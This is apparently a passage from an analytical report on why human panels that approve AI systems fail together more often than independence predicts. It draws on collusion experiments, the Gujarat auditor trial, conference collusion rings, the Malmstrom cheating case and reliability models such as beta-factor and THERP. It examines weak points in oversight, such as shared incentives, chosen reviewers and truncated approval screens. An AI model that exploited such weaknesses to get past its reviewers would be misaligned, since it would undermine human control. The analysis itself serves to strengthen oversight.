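Correlation alone cannot explain these results. If officials had been as corrupt in pairs as they were alone, pairs could have completed at most 25% of deals, however closely their choices matched. Schikora's figures for the pairs' first choices help show where the extra corruption came from.

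| | Full bribe for each | Split bribe |
|---|---|---|
| One official's first choice favours the deal | 40% | 41% |
| Both favour it, if independent | 16% | 17% |
| Both favour it at first, observed | 24% | 22% |
| Deal completed in the end | 47% | 42% |

The top two rows follow from the published shares of agreement and disagreement. Officials in pairs were more willing to make a corrupt deal from the start than single officials, and their first choices coincided more often than chance would predict. But if those choices had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials. The rest of the increase came from pairs who disagreed at first. The unwilling official could have blocked the deal by doing nothing, but 73% of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal when each official stood to receive the full bribe, and 53% did when the bribe was split.

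The chat messages suggest why. In 56% of the 132 statements, participants argued for managing the relationship with the client to earn more over time, and they mentioned the harm to others in only 12%. When someone mentioned the harm, an argument about future profit followed in the same chat more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs also bargained better. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units succeeds 15% of the time with one official and 9% with two who each receive the full amount, while a bribe of 8 units succeeds 56% of the time with one and 72% with two.

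The comparison with reviewers is less direct because a deal in the game could fail either because an official was honest or because the official kept the bribe and cheated the client, and the success rate does not separate the two. Some of what looks like greater corruption in pairs is greater reliability in doing what they were bribed to do. That distinction may not matter much to a company, since a bad case gets through only if the corrupt reviewers deliver what they promised. But the 25% success rate for single officials underestimates how many were willing to take the money. The study is also small, with 28 pairs of officials, and it cannot separate the effect of chatting from that of seeing a colleague's choice.

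Other experiments on the four-eyes principle had different results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt in both countries, both in offering and in receiving bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. The most corrupt groups were all-male in Germany and mixed in China. The data set, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published separately, covers 504 students, 64% of them women. Because the results vary this much by country and sex, a company has little basis for predicting what its own reviewers would do.

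*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested the effect of adding a second person to the side that pays the bribe. The second person made no difference in a single round and reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This is encouraging, but it bears more directly on whether two developers would try to corrupt a reviewer than on whether two reviewers would give in. It is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that repeated contact breeds collusion than it first appears.

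### Pairs who lie together about dice

Other experiments study pairs who can only cheat together, without the outsider's offer used in the bribery games. Weisel and Shalvi's *Corrupt Collaboration* describes a 2015 experiment in Germany with 20 pairs. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair did this 20 times.

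Honest pairs would match about 3.3 times in 20. These pairs claimed 16.3 matches on average. People who played both roles by themselves claimed 11.0, so they also lied a lot, but significantly less than pairs.

The two players' dishonesty was correlated. Five of the 20 first players claimed a six in every round, which made it nearly obvious that they were lying. All five of their partners then claimed a match in every round, as did only five of the second players in the other 15 pairs. Overall, a quarter of the first players and half of the second players lied this blatantly. Multiplying these shares predicts that both would do so in 12.5% of pairs, but the observed share was 25%, the highest that the individual rates allow. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that the second player reads a run of sixes as an "invitation to lie". In the terms of the chain, the run is an unspoken proposal. The numbers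 are small, but a repeat in the United Kingdom had a similar result. Both players lied blatantly in five of 40 pairs, compared with about two expected from the separate rates.

Pay also affected how many matches the players claimed. When the second player received a fixed €1, the average fell from 16.3 matches to 8.3. That is still far more than honest play would produce, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Cutting the *first* player's incentive reduced claimed matches by about as much, although only the second player could decide whether the numbers matched. A company that removes one reviewer's stake in an approval may therefore make the other more honest as well.

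Later experiments found smaller effects. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main version in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and found a similar but weaker result. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wouda and colleagues attributed the difference partly to their participants, who had a background in psychology rather than economics.

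In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* (2021), Du, Ma and colleagues seated students in Hangzhou face to face and recorded every roll with a hidden camera, so they could count actual lies. Over 45 rounds, pairs claimed an average of 14.2 false matches, while people playing alone claimed 6.9. The number of liars grew over the rounds among pairs, but not among people playing alone. Du and colleagues suggest that sitting opposite a partner may have made people more careful about their reputations, and that the first study may have overestimated the effect, as pioneering studies often do.

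| Experiment | Rounds with a claimed match, pairs | Rounds with a claimed match, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from honest play | 17% | 17% |
| Weisel and Shalvi | 82% | 55% |
| Du and colleagues | 47% | 34% |
| Mokos and colleagues (medians) | 15% to 25% | not tested |

Mokos and colleagues came closest to finding that a dishonest partner has no effect. Their participants always rolled second and believed that a student at another university rolled first, but a computer generated the first player's reports. These reports were honest for some participants and dishonest for others. The dishonest partner did not significantly increase cheating. The chance to win a small donation for charity along with one's own reward did increase it, at least for participants with a dishonest partner.

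The result is evidence against the idea that merely seeing a dishonest colleague makes people dishonest. It is weaker evidence against collusion, because the simulated player cheated subtly. About three-quarters of its reports were fours, fives and sixes, compared with half for an honest player. A participant could easily attribute that difference to luck, but could not do the same for a partner who reported twenty sixes in a row.

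### The meta-analysis

In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined the experiments available at the time, which covered 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 tasks. In tasks with repeated rounds, people lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the rounds went on. Both findings are to be expected if people gradually work out that they can rely on each other to cheat. They also mean that lying will be concentrated in some groups and rare in others, so a corruption rate averaged over many people is a poor guide to how a particular panel will behave.

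About 78% of the decisions in the meta-analysis come from the two-person dice task that Weisel and Shalvi introduced, so it provides little independent confirmation that people would behave similarly in other tasks. In the task that most resembles review, which had 288 participants, the first player claims to have rolled a particular number and may give money to the second player, who then checks the claim and decides whether to approve it. If the second player refuses, neither earns anything.

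In most of these experiments, people could not choose their partners, although colleagues often can. In *Ethical Free Riding*, Gross, Leib and colleagues let people change partners and found that dishonest people looked for partners who would also lie. Honest people did not lie, but they did not leave dishonest partners either. This kind of sorting can make dishonest pairs much more common. If 10% of reviewers are dishonest and a company pairs reviewers at random, both members will be dishonest in about 1% of pairs. If the dishonest reviewers always find each other, the share is 10%.

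Talking also helps people cheat together, even if they talk about something else. Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption* summarises two experiments in which pairs who had chatted casually were more dishonest than pairs who had not communicated. Mathilde Tønnesen, one of the researchers, says in the university's *Communication encourages groups to cheat* that the participants were complete strangers. She suggests that conversation makes people feel connected and so more inclined to cheat together. Blinded review would not prevent this if the reviewers regularly talked to each other outside the review.

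### From students to professional reviewers

Most of the participants in these experiments were anonymous students who risked nothing and could win very little. Schikora's participants earned about €14 each. Mokos and colleagues note that the original dice experiment paid for a single round chosen at random, so no one could win more than €6 from the dice. A reviewer who knowingly passes a dangerous AI system could lose their career or go to prison, and might gain a large sum.

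The evidence on whether higher stakes increase collusion is mixed. Doubling the payments in the British dice experiment did not change the number of matches claimed, while the meta-analysis found more joint dishonesty when financial incentives were high. Neither result covers sums that would change someone's life. The British experiment also tried adding a guaranteed £2 to every payment, which left the gain from lying the same. Pairs lied somewhat less, though the difference was marginally significant. This is weak evidence that well-paid reviewers would be harder to tempt than students who earn nothing if they are honest.

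Several other differences suggest that professionals would be more honest. The meta-analysis found less joint dishonesty among older people, outside the laboratory, and when third parties would suffer. Lying in the dice game only takes money from the experimenter, whereas a bad approval could hurt a patient or expose a company's customers to an attack. Employers can also check references and dismiss people. *Dishonest collaboration in an intergroup context*, by van Lent, Verwijmeren and Bijlstra, used community samples instead of students for the dice task in two of its three studies, but those participants had no professional duties to break either.

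However, laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes collusion easy at work. Colleagues can choose whom to approach, may have known each other for years, and can repay a favour long after the case is closed. Students in the experiments sat in cubicles and had less than an hour and a half to find out whether a partner they didn't know would cheat.

Private die rolls resemble real approvals in that cheating is hard to tell from chance or error. A corrupt approval in a log looks much like an ordinary mistake, just as a false six looks like a lucky roll. Error becomes a less plausible explanation only when the same people make too many such mistakes together.

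For these reasons, the rates of 25%, 47% or 82% should not go into an estimate for professional reviewers, whose rates are probably far lower. The experiments are more useful as evidence that people who decide together do not fail independently. Schikora's pairs were corrupt at several times the rate obtained by multiplying the individual rates, and the dice players' lies were correlated. But the main results concern pairs, so they do not show whether a third official with a veto in Schikora's experiment would have blocked the bribe or helped argue for it.

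A company could estimate the probability of collusion on its own panel by estimating the probability of each step separately and trying a range of values. In the example with three reviewers, raising the acceptance rate from 10% to 50% makes collusion 25 times as likely. No experiment has yet measured where in that range a real review team would fall.

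## Shared pay and personal ties in working institutions

Reviewers can share a bias without anyone proposing a deal. If one organisation pays them and controls their promotions, each has the same reason to approve what it wants approved. If they know each other well, they may also trade favours or stay silent to protect a colleague. The best evidence comes from real institutions, including environmental audits in India, academic peer review and an American nuclear missile base.

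### Auditors whom the plants choose and pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must send the regulator an environmental audit every year. The plant picks and pays the audit firm. On paper, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files inaccurate reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the plant loses control over the auditor.

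The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. A control group of 240 plants went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
- Independent engineers measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, without warning.
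- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not expect the checks. Both groups' reports could then be compared with the engineers' measurements.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
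| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

The last row gives the auditors' miss rate, calculated from the other rows. It may be somewhat too low in both columns, because the published figures subtract any readings that auditors wrongly failed from those they wrongly passed.

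Auditors in the control group reported levels of suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, in a narrow band just below the limit at 73% of plants. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. The audit firms could produce these false readings without consulting each other, because each had the same reason to report a number that satisfied the client without attracting the regulator's attention. Some probably took no measurements, since control plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly.

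In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors by comparing each firm with itself. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when someone other than the plant had assigned and paid them. An auditor's miss rate therefore depended on the arrangement as well as on the auditor.

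The product rule magnifies this effect. Gujarat's plants each had one auditor, so the trial did not measure joint failure. Suppose a plant needed approval from three auditors who judged separately. With a miss rate of 14%, all three would pass an excessive reading about 0.3% of the time. With a miss rate of 65%, they would do so about 27% of the time, a hundred times as often. An organisation that measured p on independently paid reviewers and then let the party under review pay them would underestimate the chance of joint failure by that factor, even if the three never influenced each other. If the plant could choose all three for their leniency, they might pass excessive readings more than 27% of the time.

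More truthful audits also led plants to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants with assigned auditors than among control plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Review of AI systems might likewise reduce harm if developers who expect a strict review fix more faults beforehand.

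Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but this comparison was not randomised. A company that only moved its reviewers' salaries to a central fund should not expect miss rates to fall from 65% to 14%.

### Peer reviewers who trade favours

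At large computer science conferences, the people who submit papers also review other people's. Before the organisers assign the papers, reviewers say which ones they would like to review. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes how some reviewers exploit this by asking for each other's papers and giving them inflated scores. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, but a friend can tell them.

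A small ring of colluding reviewers is much more dangerous if its members can choose their cases. Suppose ten of a conference's 5,000 reviewers collude and each paper gets three reviewers. If the organisers picked reviewers at random, all three would belong to the ring about six times in a billion. But if three members ask for a particular paper and each has an independent, even chance of getting it, all three get it one time in eight. Programmers who can ask a particular colleague to approve AI-written code have a similar freedom.

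Collusion rings exist, but nobody knows how common they are. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reports that three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such practices. After the computer scientist Michael Littman wrote about them, many more scholars told him what they had seen.

It evidently took two inquiries and outside help to establish what colleagues had done in a case involving the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture. Anonymous emails about an accepted paper led to the first inquiry, by a committee that included members of the conference's own programme committee, according to ACM SIGARCH's *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*. A second committee began work in early 2020 with professional investigators. Communications of the ACM reports that the complaints against one researcher also covered a conference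 held in 2017. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) states that several people had violated the society's publication policies. Their penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban.

Reviewers do not always need personal ties to collude. Earlier studies of collusion rings assumed that the members were lab mates or frequent co-authors, but Xing and Brian found public posts in which reviewers look for partners among strangers. An organisation that checks only whether its reviewers are friends or former colleagues would miss these arrangements.

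Anonymity gives some protection against collusion. In November 2025, a software bug at ICLR, a large AI conference, exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the total. The organisers soon learned of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes. They froze the discussions, restored the reviews to an earlier version and gave every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews. They also began to reject the papers of people who had tried to collude. The incident shows that some people were ready to make reviewers an offer once they knew their names, but not how many reviewers would have accepted.

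### The missile officers at Malmstrom

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers who operated nuclear missiles shared the answers to their monthly proficiency tests for up to two years. Each officer had a duty to report cheating and so was a check on the others, even though they were taking tests rather than reviewing anyone's work. According to the transcript of a Defense Department (2014) briefing, 100 of the base's roughly 200 missile officers eventually came under investigation. The main inquiry reviewed 88 cases and found evidence against 79 officers. Four officers at the centre of the cheating sent test material to others by phone.

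Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 by what they did:

| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for information but did not get it | 3 |

Air Force investigators discovered the cheating by chance when they searched officers' phones in a drug inquiry. At the briefing, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that if one person who knew had spoken up, "this could have been very different".

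If each of the 79 had independently had just a 5% chance of reporting the cheating, the probability that nobody did would be less than 2%. The chance may have been below 5% for most of them, because they would have had to incriminate themselves. But the five who only knew about the cheating had less to lose, and if each had independently had an even chance of reporting it, all five would have stayed silent about 3% of the time. It is more likely that many of the 79 stayed silent for the same reasons.

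The Malmstrom ring may also have stayed quiet by luck. A ring in which someone talks early never reaches 79 people, so any ring of that size must be one in which nobody talked. If there were many small rings at many bases, a few would last this long by chance. The silence at Malmstrom is therefore good evidence that a large group can stay quiet, but weaker evidence of how often large groups do.

Besides friendship, the officers shared an incentive to get perfect scores. The pass mark was 90%, but a perfect score could decide who got promoted, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. According to the Observer-Reporter, the investigation's report found that leaders had pressed for high scores while "tacitly condoning" acts that helped crew members who might fall short. Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*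 adds that no commander took part in the cheating or knew about its specific forms. Nine commanders nevertheless lost their posts, and the wing commander resigned.

Officials at the briefing gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Wilson thought the cheating would probably never have happened without the four people at the centre, which points to personal ties. But he and James also blamed a culture that demanded perfection across the missile force, which should have led to cheating at other bases too. Wilson said investigators had found no sign of it there. Reporters pointed out that investigators had mainly asked people at those bases, whereas they had searched phones at Malmstrom, so the lack of evidence from the other bases only weakly supports Wilson's first explanation.

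### Accomplices in fraud cases

These cases show that groups of insiders do collude, but not how often. The largest collection of statistics comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members investigate fraud by employees, managers and owners against their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Almost half involved more than one person.

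| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. That is plausible, but the data would look similar if large thefts needed more people, or if investigators searched harder for accomplices when more money was missing.

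The 49% in the table is the share of known frauds that involved two or more perpetrators, not the chance that a panel will collude. That chance is the share of all panels, including honest ones, that collude, and it can't be calculated from these statistics because they don't count the teams that stayed honest. The roughly 1,000 joint frauds could have come from 100,000 teams with an opportunity to collude or from 100 million, and the risk per team would be a thousand times higher in the first case.

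Even the 49% may be far from the share of joint frauds among *all* frauds, because some are easier to discover than others. Let J be the number of joint frauds and S the number committed by one person, and let d with the matching subscript be the probability that a fraud of that kind comes to light and enters the sample. Then

share of joint frauds in the sample = J × d_J / (J × d_J + S × d_S)

If investigators catch half of the lone fraudsters but only a tenth of the groups, and 49% of the frauds in the sample are joint, then about 83% of all frauds are joint. If the detection rates are reversed, the true share is about 16%. Either pattern is conceivable, because a group can hide fraud better but also has more members who might talk, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the report.

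A high share of joint frauds can mean that a control works. Suppose a company suffers 100 frauds by individuals and ten by pairs, and then requires a second approval for every payment. If the new rule stops all the individuals and none of the pairs, the share of joint frauds rises from 9% to 100%, while the total falls from 110 to ten. Someone who saw only the known cases might wrongly conclude that second approvals lead to collusion.

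Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%, so many of them were not fellow checkers. An employee who approves a supplier's false invoices for a share of the money is more like a single reviewer who takes a bribe than a panel whose members agree to pass a bad case.

The Gujarat trial avoids most of these problems because the engineers measured pollution at a sample of plants, whether or not anyone suspected the auditors, so their figures have a denominator. The Malmstrom figure, 79 of about 200 officers, has one too, but we know about the base only because of what investigators found there. Nobody has a comparable figure for panels of people who review AI systems.

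### Reviewers with one employer

When an AI company asks five employees to approve a new model, all five depend on the same employer for their pay. They may also own its shares, hope for promotion from the same managers and know that a competitor is about to release something similar. The employer is therefore a common cause of failure, as a faulty approval screen would be, but the pressure it creates is probably strongest on the decisions that matter most to the company.

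Suppose that each reviewer misses 5% of bad cases when the company has no strong preference, but passes 55% when it badly wants approval, which happens in one bad case out of ten. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1. If the reviewers never discuss a case,

P(all three miss) = 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017

That is about 17 times the 0.001 the product rule gives. For five reviewers, the joint failure probability is about 0.005, or 500 times the product. Nearly all the joint failures occur when the company wanted approval. A test with errors planted in routine work would include few or no such cases, so it would give a miss rate of about 5% for each reviewer and a joint failure risk of about one in 8,000 for a panel of three. The panel's risk is one in six on a release that the company badly wants.

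Company shares can give a reviewer a financial reason to approve a model or to reject it. Suppose a reviewer holds $2 million in shares and expects a delayed release to lower their value by 5%. Rejecting the model costs this reviewer $100,000. Approving it could lead to a serious accident, which might halve the value of the shares. If the reviewer puts the chance of such an accident at 1%, the expected loss from approval is $10,000, so approval is the better choice financially. Rejection becomes the better choice when the chance is above 10%. Equity therefore gives reviewers a reason to stop a model that would probably ruin the company, but not one that has a small chance of doing so or that mainly harms other people. Colleagues with similar holdings face much the same incentive, so adding more of them does little to offset it.

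The 65% miss rate from Gujarat should not be applied to AI companies. The plants could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, whereas an employee's salary doesn't usually depend on one verdict. The pollution mostly harmed other people, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model may have to pay for the damage. Employees may also care about safety for its own sake. But the auditors reported false readings even though the legal limits on pollution were clear numbers. Someone who judges whether a model is safe enough often has no such number, and can lean towards approval without writing anything false.

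Outside evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays may resemble the Gujarat auditors more than employees do. An evaluator known for being strict could lose the next contract. Adding such a firm to the panel brings in people with different training and colleagues, but the developer pays them too.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the three feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, while the company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Whichever account is right, such news reaches all the remaining reviewers at about the same time, so it could make several of them more cautious at once.

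Reviewers who keep quiet for such reasons are not colluding, because they have made no agreement. Each may decide alone that objecting is not worth the consequences. All three members of a panel might want to reject a model but wait for someone else to object first. The model would then get three approvals, just as if they had made a deal. Investigators who searched the reviewers' messages would find no conspiracy, and a reward for exposing one would not help.

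## How reliability engineering puts dependence into the estimate

Nuclear safety analysts regularly estimate the chance that several safeguards fail at once. A reactor may have three emergency pumps when one would be enough. If each pump fails to start one time in 1,000, the product rule gives one joint failure in a billion attempts. But a single mistake in the maintenance instructions could disable all three, and such mistakes are much more common than one in a billion. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat note in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause* that in almost all past safety studies of nuclear plants, shared causes were the main reason redundant systems were unavailable.

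According to a thesis by Hamza, the WASH-1400 study of American reactors did not treat human failures as independent, because assuming independence can give unrealistically small probabilities.

Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that giving full credit for redundancy hides real risks, while giving none makes it impossible to tell which safety investments are worthwhile. Engineers therefore keep the product of the failure probabilities but add terms for dependence.

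### The beta-factor method

The most common method for equipment dates from 1974 and adds one number to the product rule. This is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. An analyst proceeds in four steps:

1. Estimate p, the probability that one component fails for any reason.
2. Choose β.
3. Split p into a common part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p.
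4. Add the common part to the product of the independent parts.

For k components this gives

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

which is a slightly simplified version of the common-shock model. Suppose two pumps each have p = 0.001 and β is 5%. The common part is 0.00005 and each independent part is 0.00095, so both pumps fail with probability 0.00005 + 0.00095², or about 0.000051. That is 51 times the product rule's figure of 0.000001. Nearly all of it comes from the common part, so a third pump would hardly help.

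Analysts can list a shared cause as a separate event with its own probability, and use β only for shared causes that are too numerous or too obscure to list. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors that both fail if their common pipe connection clogs or if someone miscalibrates them. An analyst can list the clog and the miscalibration as two separate events.

Rausand also distinguishes the root cause of a component's failure from the *coupling factor*, which explains why the same cause affected several components. Typical coupling factors are a shared design, location, procedure or maintenance crew. The distinction suggests two kinds of remedy for AI review. If an approval screen cuts off long commands, the root cause is the faulty display, and the coupling factor is that every reviewer uses it. The organisation can repair the screen or give one reviewer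 a different one.

When engineers remove a common cause, both β and p fall. Analysts who lower β but forget to lower p increase the independent part by mistake. For example, repairing the screen would raise the estimated rate of each reviewer's independent errors. The C-factor model, a variant of this method, avoids the mistake by defining the common part as a fraction of the independent part.

### Choosing the beta factor

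Analysts can estimate β most directly from failure records, but common-cause failures are so rare that the records often contain too few of them. Analysts then rely on expert judgement, a checklist or a default value. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, different maintenance staff, training and protection from heat. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, or 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on the signals. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of the beta-factor model, all of which need some expert judgement.

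An organisation should not borrow these values for its reviewers. Reproducing the misses of the Dutch radiologists, who read mammograms without seeing each other's verdicts, takes a β of about 0.6, six times the top of the checklist's range. Even if half of the cancers that appeared between screenings had been invisible at the earlier screening, β would be about 0.45. Radiologists who read the same image have much more in common than two well-separated sensors. The estimate also attributes every shared miss beyond chance to a shock that would defeat any reader, although many of those cancers may have been only difficult to detect.

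### Groups of three or more

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. In practice, a cause may disable two pumps out of three, just as a misleading AI summary may fool only the two reviewers who read it. Here are invented results from 1,000 tests in which an engineer tries to start three pumps:

| Outcome of a test | Tests | Pump failures |
|---|---|---|
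| Exactly one pump fails | 30 | 30 |
| Exactly two fail | 3 | 6 |
| All three fail | 1 | 3 |

The pumps failed in 39 of 3,000 attempted starts, so p is 0.013. If every test with more than one failure had a common cause, nine of the 39 failures were shared, which makes β about 0.23. The beta-factor method then predicts that all three pumps fail with probability 0.003, three times the observed rate of 0.001, because it treats double failures as triple failures.

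According to Govardhan Rao and colleagues, the original beta-factor model works well for pairs but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in larger groups. But it can be too optimistic for a majority rule. At least two pumps failed in 4 of 1,000 tests, a rate of 0.004, while the model predicts 0.0033.

The *Multiple Greek Letter* model, introduced in 1983, adds a parameter for each additional component. For three pumps, β is still the fraction of one pump's failures that at least one other pump shares, and γ is the fraction of those shared failures that involve all three. In the example γ is 3/9, so a common cause disables all three with probability β × γ × p = 0.001, which matches the tests.

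The *alpha-factor* model gives the same answer but starts from failure events instead of individual pump failures, which can make it easier to use with an incident log. Here αₖ is the share of failure events that involve exactly k components. In a group of m components, the probability that a common cause disables a particular set of k is

Qₖ = k / C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₖ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ) × p

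The example has 34 failure events, so α₁ = 30/34, α₂ = 3/34 and α₃ = 1/34. For a failure of all three pumps, the formula gives 3 × (1/39) × 0.013 = 0.001.

On these numbers, if someone finds one pump broken, the chance that a common cause has disabled all three rises from 0.1% to 0.001/0.013, or about 8%. Bäckström and colleagues describe three ways to respond. The analyst can treat the failure as isolated, assume that the other pumps are also broken, or use the 8% until someone has tested them. An organisation that discovers that one reviewer missed a problem faces a similar choice about that reviewer's colleagues.

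Standard versions of these models treat all members of a group as interchangeable. That assumption may suit three reviewers from one team, but not a panel of a doctor and two security engineers.

### Five levels of dependence between people

For human error, the most influential source is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It was first published as a draft, and the final version followed in 1983. Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), sorts the dependence between two tasks into five levels. Each level has an equation for the conditional probability of error on the second task. The table applies the equations to two people who would each fail 1% of the time if they were independent.

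| Level of dependence | Equation | Second fails, given that the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence makes joint failure six times as likely as the product rule predicts. All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)p, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This is the earlier formula for the conditional error probability, p + ρ(1 − p), with a in place of ρ. For two people with equal miss rates, choosing a THERP level therefore means choosing an error correlation of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 or 1.

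The equations make each task depend only on the one before it, which can underestimate the joint failure probability for three or more people. With three reviewers, p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0909, the second misses 18% of what the first missed. An analyst who applies the same 18% to the third gets a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.18, or 0.0033. That is the bottom of the range found earlier for interchangeable reviewers who judge separately, so using the same dependence level at each step gives the most optimistic estimate possible for such a panel.

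Analysts choose a level of dependence by looking at what the two tasks have in common. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from the electricity industry's research institute, includes a decision tree that is widely used in American plants. Its branches depend on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions rely on the same cues, and how close together they are in time and place, as well as on staffing and stress. Similar questions would make sense for AI reviewers, but the levels the tree assigns are based on judgements about control rooms.

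According to EPRI, the THERP equations were originally meant for successive tasks in one process. Checking a colleague's work can fit that pattern if the work is treated as the first task and the check as the second. A checker who would miss 1% of errors working independently misses about 6% under low dependence and just over half under high dependence. A check in which the first person prompts the second, as the Sydney nurses nearly always did, presumably belongs well above the lowest level of dependence. SPAR-H, a simpler method described in the NRC's *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, has a separate adjustment for second checkers.

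The levels are less precise than they look. EPRI calls their basis "obscure", and other official guidance gives quite different numbers. Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005) suggest in *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, written for the NRC, that low to moderate dependence typically makes a second error 3 to 10 times as likely. If the basic error probability is 0.001, the second error has a probability of 0.003 to 0.01. THERP gives 0.051 to 0.144 for the same levels, more than ten times as much.

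### Estimating dependence from counts

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to replace the assumed levels with measured ones. They note that the original values had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than forty years.

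Yang and Park treat a as an unknown and solve for it. If the first action failed in w trials and both actions failed in m of those, then

a = (m − wp) / (w(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the second action would fail without any influence from earlier ones. If the second action fails no more often after a first failure than it otherwise would, a is zero. If it always fails after a first failure, a is 1.

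They applied the formula to student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates of *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, whereas THERP's "low" level is 5%. The lowest estimate comes from a pair in which the first action failed in five of 15 trials and both actions failed in one, so *a* is (1 − 5 × 0.001)/(5 × 0.999), or about 20%.

Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. For the pair with one joint failure in five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the conditional error probability runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The range of estimates across the eight pairs also leaves out pairs with no joint failures, whose estimate would be zero, so it does not show how dependent two randomly chosen actions would be.

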